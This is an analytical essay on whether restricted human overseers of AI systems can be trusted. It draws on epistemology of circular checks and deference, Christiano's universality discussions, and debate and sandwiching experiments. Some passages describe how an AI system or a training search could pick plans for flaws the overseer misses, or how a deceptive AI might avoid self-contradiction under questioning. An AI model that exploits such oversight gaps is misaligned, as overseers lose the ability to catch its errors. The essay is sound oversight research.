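She believes the first statement because she can see the gauge, and the second because she goes by the reading. The third follows from the other two. On another day the gauge reads "half", and she concludes in the same way that it matches the tank. After many days she notes that the gauge has matched the tank every time, and infers that it is reliable.

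According to reliabilism, she is now justified in believing this, because her eyesight and the gauge are reliable and her deduction and induction are sound. But she has never compared the gauge with anything except itself. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The same problem can arise without induction. If Roxanne knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could reach her conclusion after a single reading.

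According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable, because you can then use that knowledge to establish the source's reliability. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. James Van Cleve argued that the problem remains even if people know things only when their beliefs form a coherent whole, including beliefs about where their other beliefs came from. He said this requirement changes when Roxanne gains her knowledge but not how easily she gains it, since she could go through the same steps. He also argued that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, which he considered worse than accepting some bootstrapping.

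Roxanne herself can easily solve this by putting a dipstick in the tank. The dipstick might come out dry when the gauge reads "full", which would show her that the gauge is wrong.

Developers could rely on a circular check without noticing. Suppose they ask an amplified system to mark its overseers' judgements on a thousand questions, and the system works out the correct answers by consulting the same overseers. It will report that the overseers are nearly always right, whether or not they are, so the thousand results provide no independent evidence of their accuracy.

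### Investigations that cannot come out badly

Titelbaum thought that philosophers had relied too much on the feeling that bootstrapping is wrong, without explaining why it is. His explanation is that it allows what he called a no-lose investigation. An investigation of some claim is no-lose if it meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
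2. She knows in advance that by a certain time she will not have gained justification for believing that the claim is false.
3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, she will by then have justification for believing it.

He illustrates this with a king who has heard that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The source of the rumour is unreliable, so the king orders Giacomo to spend the evening telling the court about his conquests. Giacomo must tell true stories if he is a ladies' man and invent convincing ones if he isn't, and the penalty for disobedience is death. He talks all evening, and every story happens to be true.

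The evening gave the king no good reason to believe the rumour. He heard many true stories, but he knew before the jester began that he would hear stories like these whether or not the rumour was true. If the evening could justify his belief, he could have arranged an inquiry that might support the rumour but could never count against it. Roxanne is in the same position once she understands what she is doing, because she knows that she will record a match every morning.

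A check that is certain to succeed can still be a good test if you don't know beforehand that it will succeed. Suppose you drill for oil at a spot where, unknown to you, there is oil just below the surface. You will certainly find it, but the drilling is still a good test because, for all you know, the hole could come up dry. Titelbaum counts an investigation as no-lose only if the investigator can rule out a bad result in advance. He allows a few exceptions, for example when someone forgets part of the evidence along the way. He traces the general idea back to Francis Bacon through Karl Popper, who thought that a theory can be tested only if it could turn out false.

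One defense of Roxanne's reasoning, which bears directly on restricted overseers, assumes that people can always tell when they lack justification for a belief. If Roxanne finished her readings and still lacked justification for trusting the gauge, she would notice. Since she knows that a reliable gauge would have given her justification, she could then infer that the gauge is unreliable. Her investigation could therefore count against the gauge, so it would no longer be no-lose. Titelbaum proves a formal version of this.

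But the rescue requires people to notice what they lack, and a restricted overseer who misses the second meaning of a request often can't.

### Why every perspective ranks itself first

Even an honest self-assessment can carry no information. Suppose Carla thinks the probability that an AI system's plan is safe is 0.9, and Dan thinks it is 0.2. We could ask each of them whose estimate is likely to be more accurate.

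To make the question precise, we can score estimates with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the plan is safe and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the plan is safe, Carla's score is $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$ and Dan's is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$.

Let $p$ be the probability that someone actually believes, and let $q$ be any estimate that she might report. She thinks the plan will turn out safe with probability $p$ and unsafe with probability $1-p$, so the score she expects from reporting $q$ is

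$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on what she reports. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. So she always expects to do best by reporting what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and it is useful because it gives people no incentive to misreport their beliefs. It also means that everyone expects their own estimate to beat any other particular estimate:

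| Who is judging | Score they expect for an estimate of 0.9 | Score they expect for an estimate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carla, who believes 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Dan, who believes 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

Carla and Dan each expect the other's estimate to score 0.49 worse than their own. We could fill in the whole table without knowing anything about the plan. Carla would give the same answer whether she was an expert or had misread the question, so we can't use her answer to tell which is true.

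Trusting whoever expects the best score would be even worse. Carla expects 0.09 from her estimate and Dan expects 0.16 from his, but only because Carla is more confident. The expected score, $p(1-p)$, shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Someone who is certain that the plan is safe expects a perfect score of 0, but she will get 1, the worst possible score, if the plan is dangerous.

This argument applies to particular estimates that both people already know. A person can still recognise a better-informed judge. If a tossed coin is under a cup, Dan gives heads a probability of 0.5 and expects a score of 0.25. He expects anyone who lifts the cup to score 0, so he would defer to them. A restricted overseer can likewise defer to someone who has read a whole document, but only where it knows that it hasn't seen all of the document itself.

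### What a pass is worth

Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, gives an example of a worthless test. You smell the milk to check whether it is still good, and it doesn't smell sour. But you have a cold and can't smell anything. Sour milk would have smelled the same to you, so you have learned nothing about whether this milk is good. Bondy takes the principle from Stephen Wykstra. Roughly, an observation gives you a reason to believe something only if you can reasonably think that you would probably have noticed a difference if it were false.

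Bayes' theorem turns this into a calculation. Let $A$ be the claim that a perspective is adequate, meaning good enough for the judgement the developers want to base on it. After the perspective passes some check, the probability of $A$ should be

$$P(A \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(A)\,P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(\text{pass} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

The numbers that follow are made up for illustration. Suppose the developers start with a probability of 0.6 that the perspective is adequate, and an adequate perspective would pass the check 95% of the time. This looks like a good check, but the result depends on how often an inadequate perspective would pass it. If that is 90% of the time, a pass gives

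$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.57}{0.93} \approx 0.61.$$

If an inadequate perspective would pass only 10% of the time, the last product in the denominator falls from 0.36 to 0.04, and the answer rises to about 0.93.

| How often an inadequate perspective passes | Probability of adequacy after a pass | Probability of adequacy after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
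| 10% | 0.93 | 0.08 |

A check is diagnostic if an inadequate perspective would probably fail it. The check in the bottom row is diagnostic and the one in the top row is not, although an adequate perspective does equally well on both. Developers who report only that their overseer passed, or that good overseers usually pass, leave out the most important number, which is how likely an inadequate overseer is to pass.

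Roxanne's procedure is an extreme case. She will record a match every morning whether the gauge is good or bad, so if she starts with a probability of 0.6 that it is good, she should still be at 0.6 after a thousand mornings. Asking Carla whether she expects her own estimate to do best is just as uninformative. A pass can even count against a perspective. If an inadequate judge would always claim to know enough, but an adequate judge would express doubts instead 5% of the time, then hearing the claim should lower the probability that the judge is adequate from 0.6 to 0.59.

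Repeating a weak check helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent passes on the check in the top row would raise the probability from 0.6 to about 0.72. But someone who misses the second meaning of a request because she sees so little will probably miss it on the next nine attempts too, as would nine copies of her.

Some circular checks do provide evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's suggestion about eyesight. If our eyes were wrong at random, we would see a table on one glance and a horse on the next, and we would soon notice a problem. The consistency of what we see is therefore some evidence that our eyes are reliable, even though we use our eyes to collect it. But if our eyes were wrong in a systematic way, what we saw would still be consistent and we wouldn't notice the error. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that it is dogmatic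 to trust a witness merely because he says he is reliable, but that if he gives a long and detailed account, we can judge his reliability by examining it critically. A long account has many places where a careless or dishonest witness might contradict himself.

So comparing an overseer's answers with one another may reveal lapses of attention, or a copy that has stopped cooperating while the others still do. It is a poor way to find out whether the restriction removed important knowledge, because that knowledge is missing from all the answers and the resulting errors are systematic.

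Someone also has to estimate how often an inadequate perspective would pass the check, and that estimate depends on their own perspective. But this question is narrower than whether the overseer is good enough in general, and experiments can sometimes answer it. For example, developers could hide a fact from some people and see whether the check detects the gap. The result would cover only the kinds of gap that the developers had thought to create.

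### The reply that everyone has to trust something

We can't check perception and memory without relying on them, yet we use them every day and think it reasonable to do so. If circular support is worthless, it may seem that nobody can trust them or anything else. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such basic commitments to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put if the door is to turn. Someone might argue that we should accept a restricted overseer's perspective in the same way, since every check has to stop somewhere.

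Michael Bergmann has worked out in detail when stopping is acceptable. In a 2004 paper and a later book, he divided epistemic circularity into malignant and benign cases. Bondy quotes a malignant case from the book, in which a juror doubts a witness called Hank. Another juror says she overheard Hank claiming to be trustworthy, and the first juror says that this settles it. For Bergmann, the reasoning fails because the juror already doubted Hank. Circular support is malignant if, before forming the belief, the person seriously questions or doubts the source, or ought to. Otherwise it can be benign. Someone who merely suspends judgement about whether the source is reliable counts as seriously doubting it.

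The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with colour vision. If you come to doubt whether you see colours correctly, you lose your justification for all your beliefs about the colours of things. You can't restore it by looking at a tomato, seeing that it is red, and concluding that you saw its colour correctly, because your belief that the tomato is red is one of the beliefs in doubt. Someone who has never had reason to doubt her colour vision is in a better position. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) notes that Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs can't answer a person's doubts about her own faculties, but he thinks people don't have such doubts, so they rarely need circular beliefs to answer them.

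Bondy rejects this division. He thinks epistemically circular arguments are never legitimate, with or without a prior doubt. An argument from a good source looks just like an argument from a bad one, he says, so it can't give anyone a reason to think their source is good. In *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*, he describes this as the premises failing to transmit justification to the conclusion. Roxanne's case is also a problem for Bergmann. She doesn't doubt her gauge but has no information about it, and it still seems that she can't learn anything by bootstrapping. Bergmann might answer that anyone who sets out to test a gauge ought to suspend judgement about it first. That seems right, but then far fewer circular arguments would be benign, since people usually give them when they are wondering whether a source is reliable.

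Circular support fails for restricted overseers even if Bergmann is right that it is sometimes benign, because the doubt about them is specific and has a known cause. Developers deliberately removed some of their knowledge and can name part of what went, such as the ability to translate French. A sceptic who asks how you know that you aren't dreaming can't point to a comparable fault in your perception. The developers may not know whether the loss matters for a particular judgement, but it is still a reason to suspend judgement, and on Bergmann's account that makes circular support malignant. Alston would also have agreed that circular support can't persuade someone with a real doubt.

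We also need not treat the restricted perspective as a hinge. People who have read a whole request can compare their reading with that of an overseer who saw it in pieces, whereas nobody can examine perception without using it. These readers rely on their own eyesight and memory, but the overseer's restriction is no reason to doubt those, and a shared weakness in human eyesight would not explain why the two readings differ.

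## If someone who knew less would feel safe, should we?

Suppose anyone who knew only what a restricted overseer knows would feel safe running a certain AI system. The developers know more, and they have to decide how much this should reassure them. Wei Dai and Christiano discussed this in the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*. Dai said the sensible default is not to trust a perspective less informed than your own. Christiano had given no reason to depart from that default, and Dai thought this left a large part of the theory missing.

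Christiano replied that you should be pretty happy to be convinced that, "if you didn't know much chemistry", you would expect an AI system to turn out well. He said the system might still cause a chemical disaster that any chemist would have foreseen, but overall you should expect not to have a safety problem. He conceded, however, that with a better definition, people could prove what they actually wanted to know instead of what they would expect if they knew less chemistry. He also conceded that if a system is universal only from an impoverished perspective, "you may or may not be OK".

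The example is somewhat convincing. Most of what can go wrong with a plan has nothing to do with chemistry, and even people who know no chemistry have some idea of how often chemistry matters. Simple probability theory shows how far this reasoning holds.

### What a low estimate from a poorer perspective implies

The case that suits Christiano best is one where the poorer perspective is our own with some information removed. Let $r$ be the risk of disaster that a person assigns without knowing the chemistry. Let $R$ be the risk she would assign after learning it. She can't know $R$ in advance, but if she is consistent, her present estimate is the average of the estimates she might come to:

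$$r = \mathbb{E}[R].$$

For instance, if the chemistry is equally likely to reveal a risk of 2% or no risk at all, she should now say 1%.

This limits how often the chemistry can bring bad news. Suppose she says 1%, and suppose there were a 10% chance that the chemistry would raise her estimate to 20% or more. Those cases alone would add at least $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$ to the average, which is already too much. The general rule is Markov's inequality:

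$$P(R \ge a) \le \frac{r}{a}, \qquad\text{so here}\qquad P(R \ge 0.2) \le \frac{0.01}{0.2} = 0.05.$$

There is at most a 5% chance that the fuller view would show a risk of 20% or more, and at most a 2% chance that it would show 50% or more. (These figures, like the others in this section, are only illustrations.)

This is a good reason for developers to relax a little if they know chemistry but haven't yet worked out what it implies for this plan. They are in nearly the same position as someone who knows no chemistry, and they can use the 1% to estimate what they would conclude if they did the work. But it doesn't help developers who have done the work and know that two of the plan's by-products explode on contact. They are already in one of the bad cases, so it doesn't matter that bad cases are rare. They should use what they know, even though the poorer perspective lacks it.

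The calculation also fails if the restriction removes more than information, such as the awareness that something is missing. A person who knows no chemistry usually knows that the subject exists and allows for accidents she can't foresee. But an overseer who reads a request in pieces may miss its second meaning without suspecting that it has one. Her 1% is then not an average of what she might think after reading the whole request, so Markov's inequality wouldn't rule out that everyone who reads the whole request might put the risk at 30%.

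Perhaps the developers could correct for what the overseer lacks. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) suggests that when you trust an adviser's judgement but she lacks some of your evidence, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she had it. Suppose a forecaster says that rain is unlikely, but she doesn't know you have been seeding the clouds. You should ask how likely she would think rain was if she knew, rather than adopt her low probability.

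This works when the overseer is missing a fact, such as the lorry's route. If she has lost a skill, the developers would have to imagine what she would think if she still had it, and they have no good way to do that for a plan too complex for them to judge.

### When something has selected the plan

The 1% estimate also assumes that nothing picked this plan because of its flaw. Suppose an AI system can choose from 1,000 plans, and each has an independent 1% chance of a hidden flaw that only a chemist would notice. The chance that all of them are sound is

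$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

So at least one plan is almost certainly flawed, and on average ten are. If the system can recognise flawed plans and prefers them, it will almost certainly submit one. A person who knows no chemistry and judges the plan without thinking about where it came from will still put the chance that it is flawed at 1%.

The system doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. A flaw may come with an advantage that the overseer can see. Leaving out an expensive cooling step, for example, makes a plan cheaper. Suppose exactly ten of the 1,000 plans are flawed, and the system is $w$ times as likely to choose any particular flawed plan as any particular sound one. The chance that it chooses a flawed plan is

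$$\frac{10w}{10w + 990}.$$

| How the system treats flawed plans | Chance that it submits one |
|---|---|
| Chooses them as often as sound ones ($w = 1$) | 1% |
| Is 10 times as likely to choose each one | 9% |
| Is 100 times as likely to choose each one | 50% |
| Always chooses a flawed plan | 100% |

None of this contradicts the averaging rule. Someone who knew how the system chose its plans would not say 1%. The person who said 1% used a figure that is only right for a plan picked at random.

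Christiano replied to the selection problem by treating the whole search, here through all 1,000 plans, as $C$. If the search can identify the flawed plans, an overseer that is universal with respect to the search can identify them too, and will reject them.

Christiano explained to Dai why he thought this was much stronger than a fixed probability of failure. If the developers believe the overseer dominates $C$, they don't expect $C$ to be better than the overseer at finding ways to attack it. $C$ may be doing something that the overseer can't detect, but the developers won't take this as evidence that something bad is about to happen. He gave the example of an overseer that predictably overlooks some kind of consequence. If $C$ designs a plan to exploit this habit, the overseer will know about the habit too. Christiano accepted that $C$ would sometimes succeed by luck, by assuming something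 that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true.

Under this reply, the overseer needs far more resources, because it has to keep up with a long search rather than a single plan.

It also works less well when the search selects flawed plans without representing their flaws. A search for the cheapest plan may settle on one without a cooling step, although it contains no information about the danger of an explosion. An overseer could then know everything represented in the search and still approve the plan. A chemist would object, and someone who knows no chemistry might also be suspicious if she knows that unusually cheap plans often omit necessary steps. An overseer that dominates the search from her perspective would have to share her suspicion. But if her perspective has also lost this common sense, applying universality to the whole search won't restore it.

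### Training as selection

Training an AI system is also a kind of selection, on a much larger scale than choosing among a thousand plans. It makes many small changes to a model and keeps those that lead to higher reward. If the overseer who gives the reward makes a systematic error, training can favour behaviour that exploits the error, even if nobody intends this.

Hubinger's example of a deceptive system replaced by a table of its outputs shows why it isn't enough to examine the finished model. He thought that any definition of universality should also cover the beliefs of whatever helped to create the system. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, he gives distillation, or training one model to reproduce what another system does, as a realistic way for the problem to arise. If a powerful amplified system distills another system, it might produce something like the unsafe table. Every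 round of amplification relies on a step like this.

Hubinger thought it might be easy enough to extend the definition in this way, but hard to guarantee in practice that a real system meets it. Even if researchers could make everything inside a finished model transparent, that might not be enough unless they could make its training process transparent too. This would be difficult for restricted overseers, who together have to understand what a long training process discovered while each of them reads only a few words at a time.

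### Trust that survives new information

While writing his explanation of universality, Adam Shimi first took Christiano to be saying that a risk doesn't matter if people can't see it, and he strongly disagreed. Hubinger then reminded him that dominance requires the developers' trust to survive any finite information about what the overseer and the AI believe, so no amount of research into those beliefs would convince the developers that there was a danger.

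This helps with Christiano's chemistry example. Suppose the AI knows that its plan will probably cause an explosion, and the overseer doesn't. The person judging them knows no chemistry, but she may learn that the AI puts the chance of an explosion at 90% and the overseer puts it at 1%. If the overseer dominated the AI from her perspective, she would have to stay with 1%. Most people in her position would suspect that the AI had noticed something and raise their estimate, so dominance would fail, as it should. A judge who knows no chemistry can therefore still see that the overseer isn't good enough.

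She can do this only if the AI has the missing knowledge and she can recognise that it might be knowledge. Someone who has never noticed a second meaning in any request may assume the AI is faulty when it sees one. If neither the AI nor the overseer knows any chemistry, she will find no sign of the danger in their beliefs. The AI can't exploit the flaw on purpose in that case, but the plan may still cause an explosion that a chemist among the developers could have predicted.

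Shimi came to think that the standard wasn't trivially wrong. He was still unsure whether it was enough, because this depends on the perspective.

### Would a weaker kind of trust do?

Dominance requires the developers to adopt the overseer's estimates exactly. Philosophers who study deference have proposed looser standards, and perhaps a restricted overseer could meet one of them.

The traditional standard, Reflection, is close to Christiano's. It requires you to adopt an expert's opinions once you learn what they are. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, reject it because Reflection rules out deferring to experts who might be modest, meaning unsure whether their own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose the expert is 70% confident that she is the expert. Once you learn that she is, you should be certain of it, but copying all of her opinions would leave you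 only 70% confident. This matters for restricted overseers because a good one should have doubts about herself.

A popular repair, New Reflection, requires you to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose either $a$ or $b$ is true and you think they are equally likely. You know that the expert gives only a 20% chance to whichever is true. She always leans the wrong way, so you could find the truth by believing the opposite. She could do the same if she learned that she was the expert, so you satisfy New Reflection and count as deferring to her, even though she would lose every time if she bet on your behalf.

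Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to someone if, for any decision at all, you would rather let her decide for you than decide yourself. She would use her own probabilities but aim at what you want. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. With $\mathbb{E}$ for your expectations and $\mathbb{E}^1$ for the expert's, it requires that for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

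$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}^1[X] \ge t\big] \ge t.$$

If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least $t$, your own estimate should be at least $t$ too, but it doesn't have to match hers. For example, suppose the expert gives $a$ a 90% chance when $a$ is true and $b$ an 80% chance when $b$ is true. If you learn that she favours $a$, you can be certain of $a$, although she isn't. You totally trust her, and you would be right to let her bet for you.

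Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as yours, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) notes that this result applies to measures that score estimates of one quantity at a time, and looks for measures that score all of a person's estimates together.

An overseer who lacks a fact the developers know fails this looser standard too. Let $Y$ be a yes-or-no fact, and suppose the developers are certain that $Y = 1$ while the overseer gives it a 50% chance. Let $X = 1 - Y$, which the developers know is zero. The overseer's estimate of $X$ is 0.5. When the developers learn that the overseer's estimate is at least 0.5, their own estimate is still zero, so Total Trust fails. The same would happen with any overseer who wasn't certain that $Y = 1$.

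Suppose someone offers a bet that pays £3 if the lorry takes the coast road and loses £1 if it takes the mountain road. An overseer who thinks the two are equally likely expects to gain £1 on average and accepts. The developers know that the driver always takes the mountain road, so they would rather refuse.

This follows from a general theorem by Dorst and colleagues, which says that you can totally trust an expert only if your opinions are a weighted average of the opinions you think she might have. If you are certain of something and you know she isn't, no average of her possible opinions will equal yours. So under the looser standard, developers don't have to agree exactly with the overseer, but she still has to know everything they know.

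### Trust about some things

Most trust between people is limited to certain subjects. Dorst and colleagues point out that you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They suggest restricting Total Trust to the quantities that a particular question settles. Unlike global trust, this local trust can hold even when the trusted party lacks a fact.

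Suppose days are equally likely to be light or heavy. On a light day, one road has a delay of 10 minutes and the other 30. On a heavy day, the delays are 50 and 90. The overseer knows the delay on each road but not which road the driver will take, so she expects 20 minutes on a light day and 70 on a heavy one. The developers know that he will take the mountain road, but they know nothing about the day's traffic. Instead of sending the lorry, they could send a courier who is never late. The courier costs more, and they consider the extra cost as bad as 25 minutes of delay.

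If the developers decide alone, they will send the courier every day. If they let the overseer decide, she will send the lorry on light days and the courier on heavy ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the mountain road tends to be the slow one:

| Who decides | Average cost in minutes if either road is equally likely to be slower | Average cost in minutes if the mountain road is always slower |
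|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 25 | 25 |
| Overseer alone | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Developers, after hearing the delay on each road | 21.25 | 25 |

In the middle column, the developers can trust the overseer about the length of the delay even though she doesn't know the route, because the route is unrelated to the delay as far as they can tell. In the last column, the route does affect the delay. She expects 20 minutes on a light day, but the lorry takes the slower road and is 30 minutes late, so the developers would do better not to rely on her estimate.

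Local trust also doesn't require the developers to accept every answer unchanged. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, a forecaster predicts rain on four equally likely days. On one day she is certain it will rain, on another she is certain it will stay dry, and she is right both times. On the other two she gives rain a 60% chance, and it rains on one of them. If you hear her say 60%, you should think the chance is 50%. But if you had to choose in advance, you would still rather let her handle all your bets on rain than treat every day as a 50% chance. So developers can have good reason to use an overseer and still correct her, as in the bottom row of the table. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that local Total Trust is equivalent to being willing to hand over the decisions that depend on the question, as it is in the global case, but they have proved this in only one direction.

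So developers might list the quantities or decisions on which they trust the overseer. A list of separate yes-or-no facts wouldn't be enough. Dorst and colleagues used a computer search to find a case with three possibilities in which you can trust an expert about every yes-or-no fact, including what follows if some other fact is true, and yet not want her to decide for you. In their example, a bet pays 29 if the first possibility is true, loses 3 if the second is, and loses 13 if the third is. Whatever the expert's opinions turn out to be, she expects to gain at least 0.3 and accepts the bet, while you expect to lose 0.26. The difference between trusting her about facts and trusting her to decide shows up only when the bet combines the possibilities with different stakes, as real plans usually do.

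The developers also need to know what belongs on the list. In the lorry case, they have to know whether the mountain road tends to be slower. If it does and they don't realise it, they will put the delay on their list and be worse off as a result. When the overseer has lost something less definite, such as the ability to notice second meanings, the developers have to say which of the AI's tasks depend on it. They can probably do this for tasks they understand, but for a task that no person can judge unaided, they would be guessing, and asking the overseers would make the reasoning circular again.

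The developers' list must also include the question of whether the plan will cause a disaster. This is about the least local question possible, since chemistry or almost anything else could affect the answer. The developers could replace it with narrower questions, such as how hot a reactor will get. But then they need to know that the narrower questions cover every way the plan could go wrong, which is again a judgement about safety. An AI that selects plans for their hidden flaws would find the flaws that the list leaves out.

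Local trust at least gives the developers something they can investigate. For each item on the list, they can ask whether the overseer's estimates are more accurate than their own, instead of asking whether her whole perspective is good enough. Wherever someone can establish the right answer independently, the developers can check both sets of estimates against it.

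## Do tests with known answers show that human judgement is good enough?

The most direct way to test a judge is to give her questions that somebody else can already answer. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for experiments of this kind on the people who would judge AI debates. They pointed out that developers want debate for questions that have no other source of truth, because if there were one, they could train the AI on it directly. But then nobody can tell whether a debate reached the right answer. So they proposed starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge can't, and working up to harder ones.

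### People in place of machines

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using human debaters, one honest and one lying, to learn whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given judge and kind of question. The lie has to be plausible, the debaters have to know more than the judge, and the judge needs a few facts she can check.

These tests also need a liar who is good at lying. In the game about a picture that the judge can't see, the judge can expose the liar by making both players name as many details as they can in fifteen seconds, because people find it hard to invent details that fast. An AI might find it easy, so if the honest player won this way, we would learn little about AI debaters.

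They also tried a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. In one, even the layperson who was present picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that small changes to the set-up can reverse the result.

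Irving and Askell guessed that debate amplifies a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge above some threshold of ability would see past her biases once a debater pointed them out, while a judge below it would reward debaters who exploited them. They didn't know which side of the threshold people fall on, or whether there is a single threshold.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a related test in 2021, called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a non-expert supervising the model with some oversight method, and an expert who can reliably evaluate the output checking how well the supervision worked. The smaller the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision, the better the method. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) gives an example from Google DeepMind,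 where the AI assistant is better at checking facts than the raters but worse than professional fact-checkers.

This design suits restricted overseers well because the developers know things that the overseer doesn't, so they can act as the experts on any task they can do themselves.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022. People answered multiple-choice questions while talking to an AI model that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and others from QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension of long passages. On both, people with the model did better than people alone or the model alone.

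*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises the mixed results of experiments on debate. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer QuALITY questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues gave a text to the debaters but not to the judge, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar set-up and found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on many tasks and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on.

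A judge who can't read the text is a mild version of a restricted overseer, so the successes are encouraging. But the judge in these experiments lacked a passage that debaters could quote to her, rather than a skill.

Consultancy is also a weaker baseline than it looks. The experimenters told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed everything would score 50%. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in the human version happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In practice, people will mostly consult systems that are usually right, and a judge who believes everything such a system claims can score highly.

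### Did the judges judge, or did they defer?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Confirmation bias*, starting from what they call a dependency trap. People want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there. Restricted overseers may face a similar circularity, although people in the dependency trap can read as much as they like.

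Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found that, on the factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer did worse. Conversations that ended in a right answer had 4.5 human turns on average, and those that ended in a wrong one had 5.6. In a second set of data the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, one might expect the opposite. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

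This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating anything. Take 100 questions, of which the model gets 70 right (the numbers are invented). The person knows the answers to 20, and the model gets 8 of those 20 wrong. If she answers her 20 and copies the model on the other 80, she scores

$$20 + (70 - 12) = 78.$$

She gained eight points only because she knew eight answers that the model didn't. With a better model that gets 95 right, including all 20 that she knows, she scores 95, the same as the model would have scored without her.

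The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, which would also link long conversations to wrong answers. The pattern doesn't appear in the reading comprehension data, where people also beat the model, so something else must have helped them there. But other work supports the worry that complementary knowledge is running out. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) finds that simply combining human and AI judgements was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the items.

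### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. They chose questions that few participants could answer unaided, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and in fact it was right on three questions out of four.

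In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions. They gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and then gave a new probability. Before the conversation, half of them read an argument for each answer, much like a one-round debate. Overall, reading both arguments did not significantly change how much people's accuracy improved. But on the questions the AI had got wrong, people who read both arguments did better than those who didn't. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

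The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a stronger model, and then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer. The lists didn't help. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the lists got 72% right and those without got 74%. This difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for each correct answer and changed some of the instructions.

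| Who answers | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| People without AI | 55%, from their own knowledge | 73%, with online research |
| People with the AI's help | 69% | 74% |
| People with the AI's help and the extra aid | 73% | 73% |

The 73% for people without AI in the second experiment comes from a separate group of only ten. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than almost everyone.

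The most worrying result is that participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after looking things up online, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so searching was of some use. Recchia and colleagues think that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, without checking whether its conclusion followed. This would be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

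Some participants did catch the AI's mistakes. The researchers studied 72 conversations from the first experiment in which the participant was right even though the AI was wrong at first. In 20, the AI simply switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the AI or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. These are real skills, but an AI with consistent false beliefs, or one good at deception, might not contradict itself.

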